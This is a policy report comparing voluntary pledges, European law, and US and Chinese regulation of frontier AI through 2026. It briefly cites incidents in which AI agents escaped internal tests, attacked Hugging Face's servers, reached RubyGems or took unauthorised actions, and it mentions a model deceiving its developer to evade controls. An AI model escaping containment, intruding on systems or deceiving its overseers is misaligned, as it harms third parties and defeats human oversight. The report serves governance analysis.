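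The OECD, a policy organisation of mostly rich countries, added a reporting system in February 2025. Any developer of advanced AI can fill in a questionnaire about how it applies the code. The questions cover how the developer finds and reduces risks, secures its systems, handles incidents, labels AI-generated content and assigns responsibility among its managers. The OECD publishes the answers and asks for regular updates. About twenty organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, filed the first reports that spring.

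The OECD questionnaire makes companies easier to compare because they all answer the same questions. But participation is voluntary, each company decides how much to say, and the OECD does not inspect companies to check their answers. A developer that says it has a process for handling incidents does not have to list the incidents.

The reporting framework was updated in May 2026 alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers. The leaders' texts from Évian a month later did not mention the Hiroshima process, according to Tanner and colleagues. Companies could reasonably conclude that the leaders would not read their next reports, and might put less effort into them as a result.

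### The network of AI safety institutes

Several governments have set up their own institutes to test frontier models. At Seoul, ten countries and the European Union signed a statement of intent to cooperate on AI safety science, annexed to *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024). The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. Its members included Britain, Japan, Singapore, Kenya and the EU, but not China.

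The network tries to make test results comparable. In joint exercises, institutes in different countries run the same tests on the same model, often in several languages, and investigate why their results differ. Small choices, such as how many attempts the model gets or what tools it may use, can matter a lot. This work has to come before any international limit, because a shared threshold would be useless if two institutes disagreed about whether a model can help build a weapon.

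The British and American institutes and the international network have all dropped the word "safety" from their names. Britain's institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes the network's technical work well enough and probably helped keep the United States in it. It also moves the network further from judging whether a model is safe enough to release, which it never had the authority to do.

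Members of the network can also work in pairs. Britain and Canada renewed a partnership in October 2026 to share information on frontier risks and explore coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Their institutes' checks can be useful, as when Britain's institute discovered unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5. But the network has no legal right to see a model before its release.

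### The Paris Call of November 2026

France returned to the subject of AI safety after the summer's break-ins. On 9 November 2026 President Macron brought together about fifty leaders, executives and researchers, most of them by video, and published the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states as original signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil society groups signed too, including SaferAI and Yoshua Bengio's safety organisation, LawZero.

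The list in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but leaves out Sakana AI. 10 Downing Street announced in *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) that Britain would also promote international AI standards during its G20 presidency in 2027.

The signatories made three main commitments:

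- Governments, researchers and developers will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They will publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format and create a public repository, which could include test methods and results.
- Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and support independent evaluation where it is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They will also have ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use.
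- All parties will improve the sharing of warnings about serious incidents, and governments will offer whistle-blowers confidential channels.

The shutdown commitment goes beyond Seoul by expressly covering models that a company has not released. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing. Governments also recognised that the law should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. This comes closer than earlier summit pledges to promising that foreign victims could get compensation.

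Other parts are weaker than they appear. The signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, but a developer whose host state has no such standards has nothing to comply with. On incidents, they agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They set no deadline for reporting incidents and did not say who must be told. The *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), as published by the Élysée, lists verification among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian copy omits the word from the same sentence.

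Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Nor did Amazon, xAI or any Chinese developer. The United States and China have therefore not promised to hold their companies to the Paris Call, and the signatories that compete with Google have accepted commitments that Google has not. The US government had already made its own voluntary agreement with AI executives in September.

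CeSIA said that the Paris Call is too weak, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared risk limits. The text supports this criticism. It requires companies to be able to shut a model down but does not specify when they must do so, and it does not repeat the Seoul promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous. France could answer that agreeing on a limit first requires agreeing on how to measure the risk, which the common framework is meant to solve. But governments have been setting themselves that task since Seoul, and the new text sets no deadline for it.

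The table puts the voluntary arrangements to the five questions.

| | Whom does it bind? | What must developers disclose? | Who checks? | Who judges? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Nobody in law; 20 companies made promises | A safety framework and how they apply it | Mostly the company itself | Nobody officially | Bad publicity |
| Hiroshima process | Nobody | Answers to a questionnaire, if they take part | Nobody | Nobody | Nothing |
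| Network of institutes | Nobody | Whatever they agree to show | Institutes, where they have access | Nobody | Nothing |
| Paris Call | Nobody in law; its signatories made promises | Capabilities, limitations and known risks | Independent evaluators "where appropriate" | Nobody new | Bad publicity |

### The case for voluntary pledges

Pledges are quicker to agree than laws. The Seoul commitments came eighteen months after ChatGPT's release, while the EU was still finishing its AI Act. Wang and colleagues add that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches and can bring practices closer together in countries with very different laws. A legislator writing about safety frameworks in 2023 would have had one or two examples to study.

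Outsiders could also check the pledges without a treaty if companies let them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes how reviewers could turn a vague commitment into specific controls, as auditors already do in finance. For example, "we will protect our model weights" might become a rule that no employee can copy them without a colleague's approval, and a reviewer could test whether the rule works. At the time of SaferAI's scoring, G42 had promised yearly external audits. Anthropic had promised outside reviews about once a year of whether it had followed its procedures, but not of whether those procedures made its models safe.

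The best argument for pledges is that they can become law. The pledge on safety frameworks that companies made in Seoul became a legal duty in the EU and California in a little over a year. The EU's code of practice, which companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires signatories to give regulators a safety framework that meets set criteria. California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, with fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework.

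However, California's approach of fining companies for breaking their own frameworks gives them a reason to promise less. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation, and a framework full of phrases like "may consider" is very hard to violate. A million-dollar fine is also small for a company that spends billions on computing. A law can avoid these problems by setting its own minimum requirements and scaling fines with a company's revenue.

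So far, pledges seem to work best for actions that take little effort and are easy to see, such as publishing a document. They have done much less to make companies accept limits, or to let outsiders check the facts against a company's wishes. If the governments that signed the Paris Call made its commitments conditions of sale, those commitments would also bind Google and Meta.

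## Binding law in Europe: the Council of Europe convention and the EU AI Act

Europe has produced two binding instruments on AI. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a treaty that has not entered into force, places duties on governments and leaves them much choice about how to treat companies. The European Union's AI Act places duties directly on companies, including American and Chinese ones. Since 2 August 2026, the EU has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for breaking it.

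### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. Its earlier treaties include the Budapest Convention on computer crime. It opened the AI convention for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and countries outside Europe can join.

A government that joins must make sure that the development and use of AI respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In practice, it has to:

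- make sure that someone documents AI systems that could significantly affect human rights, and that the authorities and, where appropriate, the people affected can see the records;
- let those people complain to an authority and obtain a remedy;
- have rules for assessing and reducing risks, and consider banning uses that are incompatible with human rights;
- give independent bodies the job of overseeing compliance.

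These duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, each state can either apply the convention's obligations directly or take "other appropriate measures" that fit the convention's purpose. Giving states this choice was a compromise with the United States, which had pressed for a treaty limited to the public sector. The text does not specify how strict the other measures must be, so a government could probably argue that guidance and voluntary codes are enough.

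States need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law. A frontier model could therefore be exempt when an intelligence agency uses it but covered when a public hospital does. The convention does not cover national defence, nor does it cover research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

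The governments that join will meet in a Conference of the Parties, which can consider amendments and recommend how to interpret the text. Within two years of joining, and regularly after that, each government must report on what it has done. The conference cannot inspect a company or fine a government.

The convention had 21 signatories by late October 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. They included the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and Israel, but not China. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The European Parliament had given its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

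The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so its ratification does not count toward those three. The convention takes effect at least three months after the fifth ratification, so even if four more governments had ratified in the last week of October, it could not have taken effect before February 2027.

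The convention's effect on companies will depend on what governments declare. Norway has declared that it will apply the obligations to private companies, while Ukraine chose other measures. The EU declared that it would apply the convention to private companies through the AI Act, so its ratification adds little or nothing to what a developer selling in Europe already has to do. The United States, which hosts most frontier developers, signed under the Biden administration, but the Senate has not approved the convention, so the country is not bound by it.

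### What the AI Act requires of frontier developers

As an EU regulation, the AI Act applies in all 27 member states without their parliaments having to pass it. Article 2, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A developer based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it, so that the regulator has a contact there.

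Every developer of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Stricter duties apply to models that pose systemic risk, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, describes as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time.

*Article 51, EU AI Act* presumes that a model has the capabilities that put it in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips, each doing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would reach that total in 2.5 million seconds, or roughly a month. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will meet the threshold, and it can argue that the model is not dangerous enough to count. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold and change the threshold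 as hardware and algorithms improve. The threshold is a simple way to decide which models deserve attention, but it measures danger only roughly.

Article 55 gives the developer of such a model four further duties:

- **Evaluate** the model, including by having people attack it to find its weaknesses.
- **Assess and reduce** systemic risks in the EU. The Commission's list of these includes chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control.
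- **Secure** the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.
- **Report** serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, without undue delay.

The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An agent that only reads some files may cause none of these, so lawyers could disagree about whether the attack on Hugging Face qualified.

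### The code of practice

These duties take up only a few lines in the Act. A code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains how to carry them out. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories agree to write a safety framework, as the Seoul commitments also require, and to send the AI Office a report on each new model. After learning that its model was involved, a signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days to report a death. OpenAI took almost four weeks after discovering the Medicare breach to tell Australia about it, although a report under the code would have gone to the AI Office, not the Australian government.

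Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. None of the large Chinese developers was on the first list of signatories.

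A company that refuses to sign the code must still comply with the law. Under Article 55(2), reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a developer that follows neither the code nor an official European standard must show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) adds that the Commission has promised signatories more trust and told non-signatories to expect more requests for information. Meta can therefore choose its own method of compliance but must persuade the Commission that it works.

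### The AI Office's powers

The developers' duties have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents from any developer of general-purpose models. If the documents are insufficient, or the EU's panel of 60 independent experts raises an alert about a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so. The developer must give the evaluators access to the model, including its source code. The AI Office can then require the developer to reduce the risk, and in extreme cases it can restrict the model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it.

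The AI Office does not have to rely on the test data that developers choose to share, unlike the government experts the UN's Panel described. A recall would be less useful for an open model, because nobody can take back weights that people have already downloaded.

A developer under scrutiny can offer commitments to reduce a risk. Christoph notes that the Commission can make these commitments legally binding and close the matter, as it often does in competition cases. This could produce a fix within months instead of a court case lasting years, if the commitments are specific enough to check.

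### What a fine would cost

Article 101 of the AI Act limits fines to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same limit applies whether the company breaks its duties, withholds information or refuses access to a model. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with less than €500 million in turnover. The EU's courts can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

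A developer with €40 billion in annual turnover risks a fine of up to €1.2 billion, about eleven days' sales. If skipping the required tests lets it release a model three months before its competitors, and this raises sales by 15% over that quarter, it takes in an extra €1.5 billion, more than the largest possible fine. The company would also consider the chance that it won't be fined. If it has a one-in-four chance of paying the maximum, the expected cost is €300 million. The extra profit would be smaller than the extra sales because running the models is expensive, but customers who build products on the first model may stay for years.

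Losing the EU market would be a bigger threat than the fine. If the EU provides a fifth of the same company's turnover, a withdrawal would cost it about €670 million in sales a month, exceeding the maximum fine in less than two months. The maximum fine also varies oddly between competitors. Christoph calculates that 3% of turnover would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company, because the percentage applies to its advertising revenue too. OpenAI's maximum fine for the same conduct would be much lower.

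Fines go to the EU's budget, not to victims. People who suffer injury or property damage can claim compensation under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. But only individuals can claim, so it would not help a company in Hugging Face's position.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told the news site Euractiv that the requests covered how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies also had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. If a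 company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By mid-October, the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about the summer's break-ins, after judging their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

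By early December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic, though journalists have called its requests for information an investigation. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open proceedings, perhaps that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission had not announced any fine, recall or compulsory evaluation involving a frontier model.

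Four months is a short time to judge a regulator. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened a case against X, formerly Twitter, in December 2023, a few months after the relevant duties began, and fined the company €120 million two years later. At the same pace, a case against OpenAI would end around the beginning of 2029, when the models involved would be long obsolete.

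A shortage of staff could slow the AI Office down further. In July a Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 employees, 38 of them in the AI safety team. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported that the safety and compliance teams had 71 people between them, and that the Commission expected to add about 40 posts in 2027. The campaign group Pour Demain has recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. The AI Office can hire outside experts, but few people are qualified to evaluate a frontier model, and many of them work for the AI companies. SaferAI's Chloé Touzet told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models, which seems the only realistic plan with its current staff.

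### What the 2026 amendments changed

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, weeks before the new powers began. The amendments postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, from August 2026 to December 2027. They postponed the rules for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws from August 2027 to August 2028. They also banned, from 2 December 2026, systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

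The duties of frontier developers and the powers to enforce them stayed in place, so it would be misleading to say that the EU delayed the AI Act for these companies. The AI Office now also supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and systems built into very large online platforms. The same small staff has to handle this extra work.

### Models that a company tests or uses internally

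The most important legal dispute concerns models that are not for sale. The Act regulates products, and most of its duties depend on a company "placing on the market" a model or "putting into service" a system. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before that point. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that term refers to planned trials, and OpenAI and Anthropic had meant their tests to stay in a closed environment.

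The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that developers must deal with a model's systemic risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The argument is fairly strong for a model that is also on sale in the EU, because the duty to reduce risk applies to the model, not to each use of it. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face was OpenAI's flagship, Sol. Cornelißen notes that the Commission would not say which model versions were available in Europe.

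The argument is weaker for a model that a company never releases. A developer could keep its most capable system for its own research, perhaps to help build the next model, and sell Europeans a less powerful one. The Act's introduction suggests that using a model purely internally does not count as placing it on the market if that use is not essential to a product and does not affect people's rights. An agent that breaks into someone else's server might well affect their rights, but the AI Office would learn of it only afterwards.

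Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that experts disagree on what the AI Office can do about a model before its release. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin pointed out that a developer can answer a threatened recall by saying it has already shut the model down and moved to another one. He suggested that regulators spell out which safeguards they could require in advance, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the company solves the problem.

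The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The reporting duty applied in May, but the power to fine did not, so a fine for that failure alone could be challenged in court.

The table puts the two European instruments to the five questions.

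| | Council of Europe convention | EU AI Act, for frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | States that ratify it, once it is in force | Companies that place models on the EU market |
| What must they disclose? | States report on what they have done | Documentation, test results and serious incidents |
| Who checks? | National oversight bodies | The AI Office and experts it appoints |
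| Who judges? | National authorities and courts; the Conference of the Parties can only recommend | The Commission, subject to the EU's courts |
| What follows a breach? | Whatever national law provides | Fines of up to 3% of turnover, or loss of the EU market |

### Whether the Act burdens innovation

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-machine maker ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years. They said unclear and overlapping rules were making it hard for European companies to compete. EU lawmakers later accepted part of the complaint. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act that July, says delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities had made the burden of compliance "heavier than expected".

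Compliance also has fixed costs, which matter more to small companies. Google can afford twenty more lawyers far more easily than Mistral can. A law motivated mostly by concern about American developers could therefore protect them from their main European competitor.

Supporters can reply that the admission in the amendments concerned high-risk uses, which involve thousands of ordinary businesses. The systemic-risk duties apply to a small group of companies that spend tens or hundreds of millions to train a single model, and most of them had already promised in Seoul to do much of what the Act requires. The Act also helps smaller companies by entitling those that build on someone else's model to documentation about it. Europe had few frontier developers before the Act, and a shortage of investment and computing power seems a more likely reason.

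The reply is convincing about cost but less so about uncertainty. A company can budget for a test more easily than for a rule whose scope is disputed. The Commission says the rule covers a model's whole life, lawyers say it may not, and a court ruling may be years away. That uncertainty also harms enforcement, so both sides have a reason to want the law clarified.

### Whether European law becomes a global standard

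When the EU signed the Council of Europe convention in 2024, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that the AI Act "goes global", Eunews reported. Two years later, no one other than the EU had ratified the convention. The AI Act itself could still spread if companies apply it everywhere or other legislatures copy it.

Whether the Brussels Effect occurs depends on how hard it is for a company to offer a different version of its product in Europe. Features are easy to vary by region. Google opened its chatbot Bard to about 180 countries in May 2023, but Europeans had to wait until July. In 2024 Meta's licence for the versions of Llama 3.2 that can interpret images excluded companies and individuals based in the EU. Both decisions had more to do with data protection than with the AI Act, but they show that a developer can treat Europe separately.

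Safety testing is harder to split by region. A company trains a model once and does most of its testing before release, so a test it runs to satisfy EU regulators also benefits users elsewhere. The same is true of securing the model's weights. If the Act changes behaviour outside Europe, it will probably do so in these two areas. The effect disappears if a developer keeps a model out of Europe, although most of the largest American developers signed the code instead of leaving.

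The evidence that legislatures are copying the EU is mixed. California's law and South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, both have special duties for models above a computing threshold, but their threshold is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. Safety frameworks are a poor example of European influence, because they came from the companies and the Seoul summit.

Countries that have not copied the EU's rules get limited help from them. The AI Office has to keep the documents it obtains confidential, so the Australian government, for example, could not simply read what OpenAI sent to the Office. Anyone can report an alleged breach through the complaint tool the Office launched in August, but the tool covers only the AI systems that the Office supervises, and a complaint does not oblige the Office to act. The duty to reduce risk also refers only to risks in the EU.

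Other governments may also be deterred by the American response to EU regulation. In December 2025 the Trump administration barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who championed Europe's digital rules, from entering the United States. The Commission still announced an €890 million fine on Google under a separate competition law, after which President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", Soares reported in July. The pressure has not stopped enforcement, though it may affect the size and timing of penalties in ways outsiders cannot see. A country with a smaller market would find it much harder to fine an American developer and accept the consequences for its trade.

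## The United States and China: national control and an incident channel

The United States and China can give orders to their own AI companies without a treaty or a threat to close a market. In June 2026, the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models. Since 2023, China has required companies to register public AI services. In September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but they have not said which incidents it will cover.

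### The executive order and the withdrawn models

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. The order requires federal agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, then decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".

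Under the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), a developer can volunteer to give the US government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners". That sharing may happen well before the model's public release. The order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

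The order leaves the purpose of this access unclear. Tanner and colleagues point out that it does not directly mention testing, and that the only task it gives the government during the 30 days is to identify covered models. The US testing institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, already had agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, and in May it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It is unclear whether the new access will feed into those evaluations or run separately.

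Ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed licensing, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July, nineteen days later. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice.

Congress designed export controls for things like missile parts and advanced chips. The controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before a company supplies sensitive technology to foreigners, including those living in the United States. The department can impose the requirement on a single company by letter, without public consultation, and the law shields most of its decisions from ordinary court review. A wilful violation can carry up to 20 years in prison. Almost any public AI service has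 foreign users, so a developer that can't reliably identify them may have to withdraw a model from everyone to comply.

A host state can therefore act against a frontier developer much faster than the EU's AI Office has so far. But these measures only controlled who could use a model. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal tests in July, and neither the executive order nor a limit on customers would have required OpenAI to contain those tests better. Trump and AI executives reached another agreement in September, but it was voluntary, so it gave the government no new power to punish a company.

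### State laws and the bills in Congress

The most detailed American duties for frontier developers come from the states. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and its strictest rules apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using over 10²⁶ operations. Besides publishing a safety framework, they must:

- publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it;
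- send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months;
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The last duty is narrow, because loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls counts only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. These limits help explain why California officials thought the Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold.

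New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office inside the state's financial regulator will oversee them. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, the same as in California, and up to $3 million for later ones. A developer with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in $3 million in about forty minutes, so the main deterrent is the embarrassment of a public lawsuit.

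Neither state lets a victim sue a developer for breaking these rules. California can share incident reports with the federal government and other state agencies, but the law exempts the reports from public records requests and does not provide for sharing them with another country. The Trump administration dislikes state regulation in general, and in December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

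Congress has passed no equivalent. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, described three main proposals in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ as follows:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, in its revised form, sets no binding federal safety standards.
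- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require the government's approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

The SAFE AI Act would do the most for victims. A company in Hugging Face's position might no longer have to prove that the developer was careless. The draft might also help foreign victims, depending on whom it counts as a third party and whether American courts accept their claims. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, and any bill that Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027 lapses. The new Democratic majorities would then have to reintroduce it and either get Trump's signature or find enough Republican votes to override his veto.

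### China's registration system

China's main rules on generative AI have been in force since August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in mainland China. A company whose service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In practice, these requirements apply to nearly every general chatbot. The CAC had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

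The official standard for the assessment, issued in 2024, required a company to prepare at least 2,000 test questions and show that at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers were acceptable. It also required at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer, and the model had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of them. Local officials also test models themselves. Most of the risks in the standard concern political content, discrimination, privacy and commercial wrongdoing, so a model could pass even if it were very good at breaking into computers.

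China's rules exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public. If an internal test in China led to an attack like the Hugging Face one, the rules probably wouldn't cover it, although the country's general cybersecurity and criminal law would still apply. The same gap exists in California and perhaps in the EU, and much of the trouble in 2026 involved models that fell into it.

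The CAC has strong legal powers over registered services. It can make a company explain its training data and algorithms, order corrections and suspend the service. In January 2026, amendments to the Cybersecurity Law raised the maximum fine to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million. However, there is no public record of a Chinese authority penalising a frontier developer because its model had dangerous abilities or its agent escaped. Outsiders cannot tell whether no such case has happened or the government has dealt with it privately.

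Chinese regulators have punished large technology companies for other things. In 2021 the competition authority fined Alibaba, now one of the country's main AI developers, 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market position. Later that year an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a severe flaw in Log4j, free software that companies worldwide use, and told the American foundation that maintains it, which needed the warning to fix the flaw. According to Chinese press reports, the industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry. A Chinese developer that discovers an incident abroad might reasonably conclude that it should tell Beijing first and ask permission before telling the victim.

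On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, the Chinese news site ifeng reported. A law covering the whole life of a system could close the gap for internal testing. The government had already included a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but left it out of the plan for 2025.

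### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China also wants an international body of its own. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and Xi Jinping promoted it at that year's Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it, with Shanghai as the tentative headquarters, according to Tanner and colleagues. Asia Times reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly from the global South, at the same conference. The two figures match if China is the 29th signatory.

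Chinese officials describe the organisation as a platform for countries to deepen cooperation on innovation. An action plan released at the conference covers eight areas, including computing power, open ecosystems and "security governance". For a country with few data centres and engineers, this could be more useful than another declaration on risk. But a platform for cooperation does not inspect or fine companies. If its members wanted to investigate an incident involving a Chinese developer, they would have to question the company in a body that China proposed and is likely to host.

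The United States has built a rival group. In June, it and 34 other countries signed a statement in Washington supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. The summit was mainly about supply chains for chips and minerals, and the United States offered its partners projects and funding. A government without a frontier developer can therefore get chips, training or investment from the United States or China, but neither group has offered it a way to question the host country's companies.

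### From Bessent's proposal to the September agreement

The two governments had discussed AI before. In November 2023 their leaders agreed in California to start an official dialogue on it, and the first round took place in Geneva in May 2024, according to Fudan University. There was no second round, but in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

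The idea returned in May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing and the two leaders agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI. A Chinese spokesman confirmed the agreement (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). In July, Quartz (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side and that China wanted technical rather than political talks. That month, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommended a modest exchange of technical practices instead of an arms-control deal. It also recommended that each delegation include both senior officials and technical experts, because the Geneva meeting had stalled without that mix.

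Bessent met Chinese officials in New York on the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington. According to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) carried the Chinese account, which described the wider economic talks as candid, in-depth and constructive. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* adds that the officials discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats.

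Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. After he left, the two governments published almost identical promises, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. Each side's text commits it to:

- a dialogue to exchange views on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026" in the American version and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one;
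- a communication channel for incidents.

The two governments disagreed about what to call the technology. The American text uses "super intelligence", which Trump prefers because he thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text still uses "AI".

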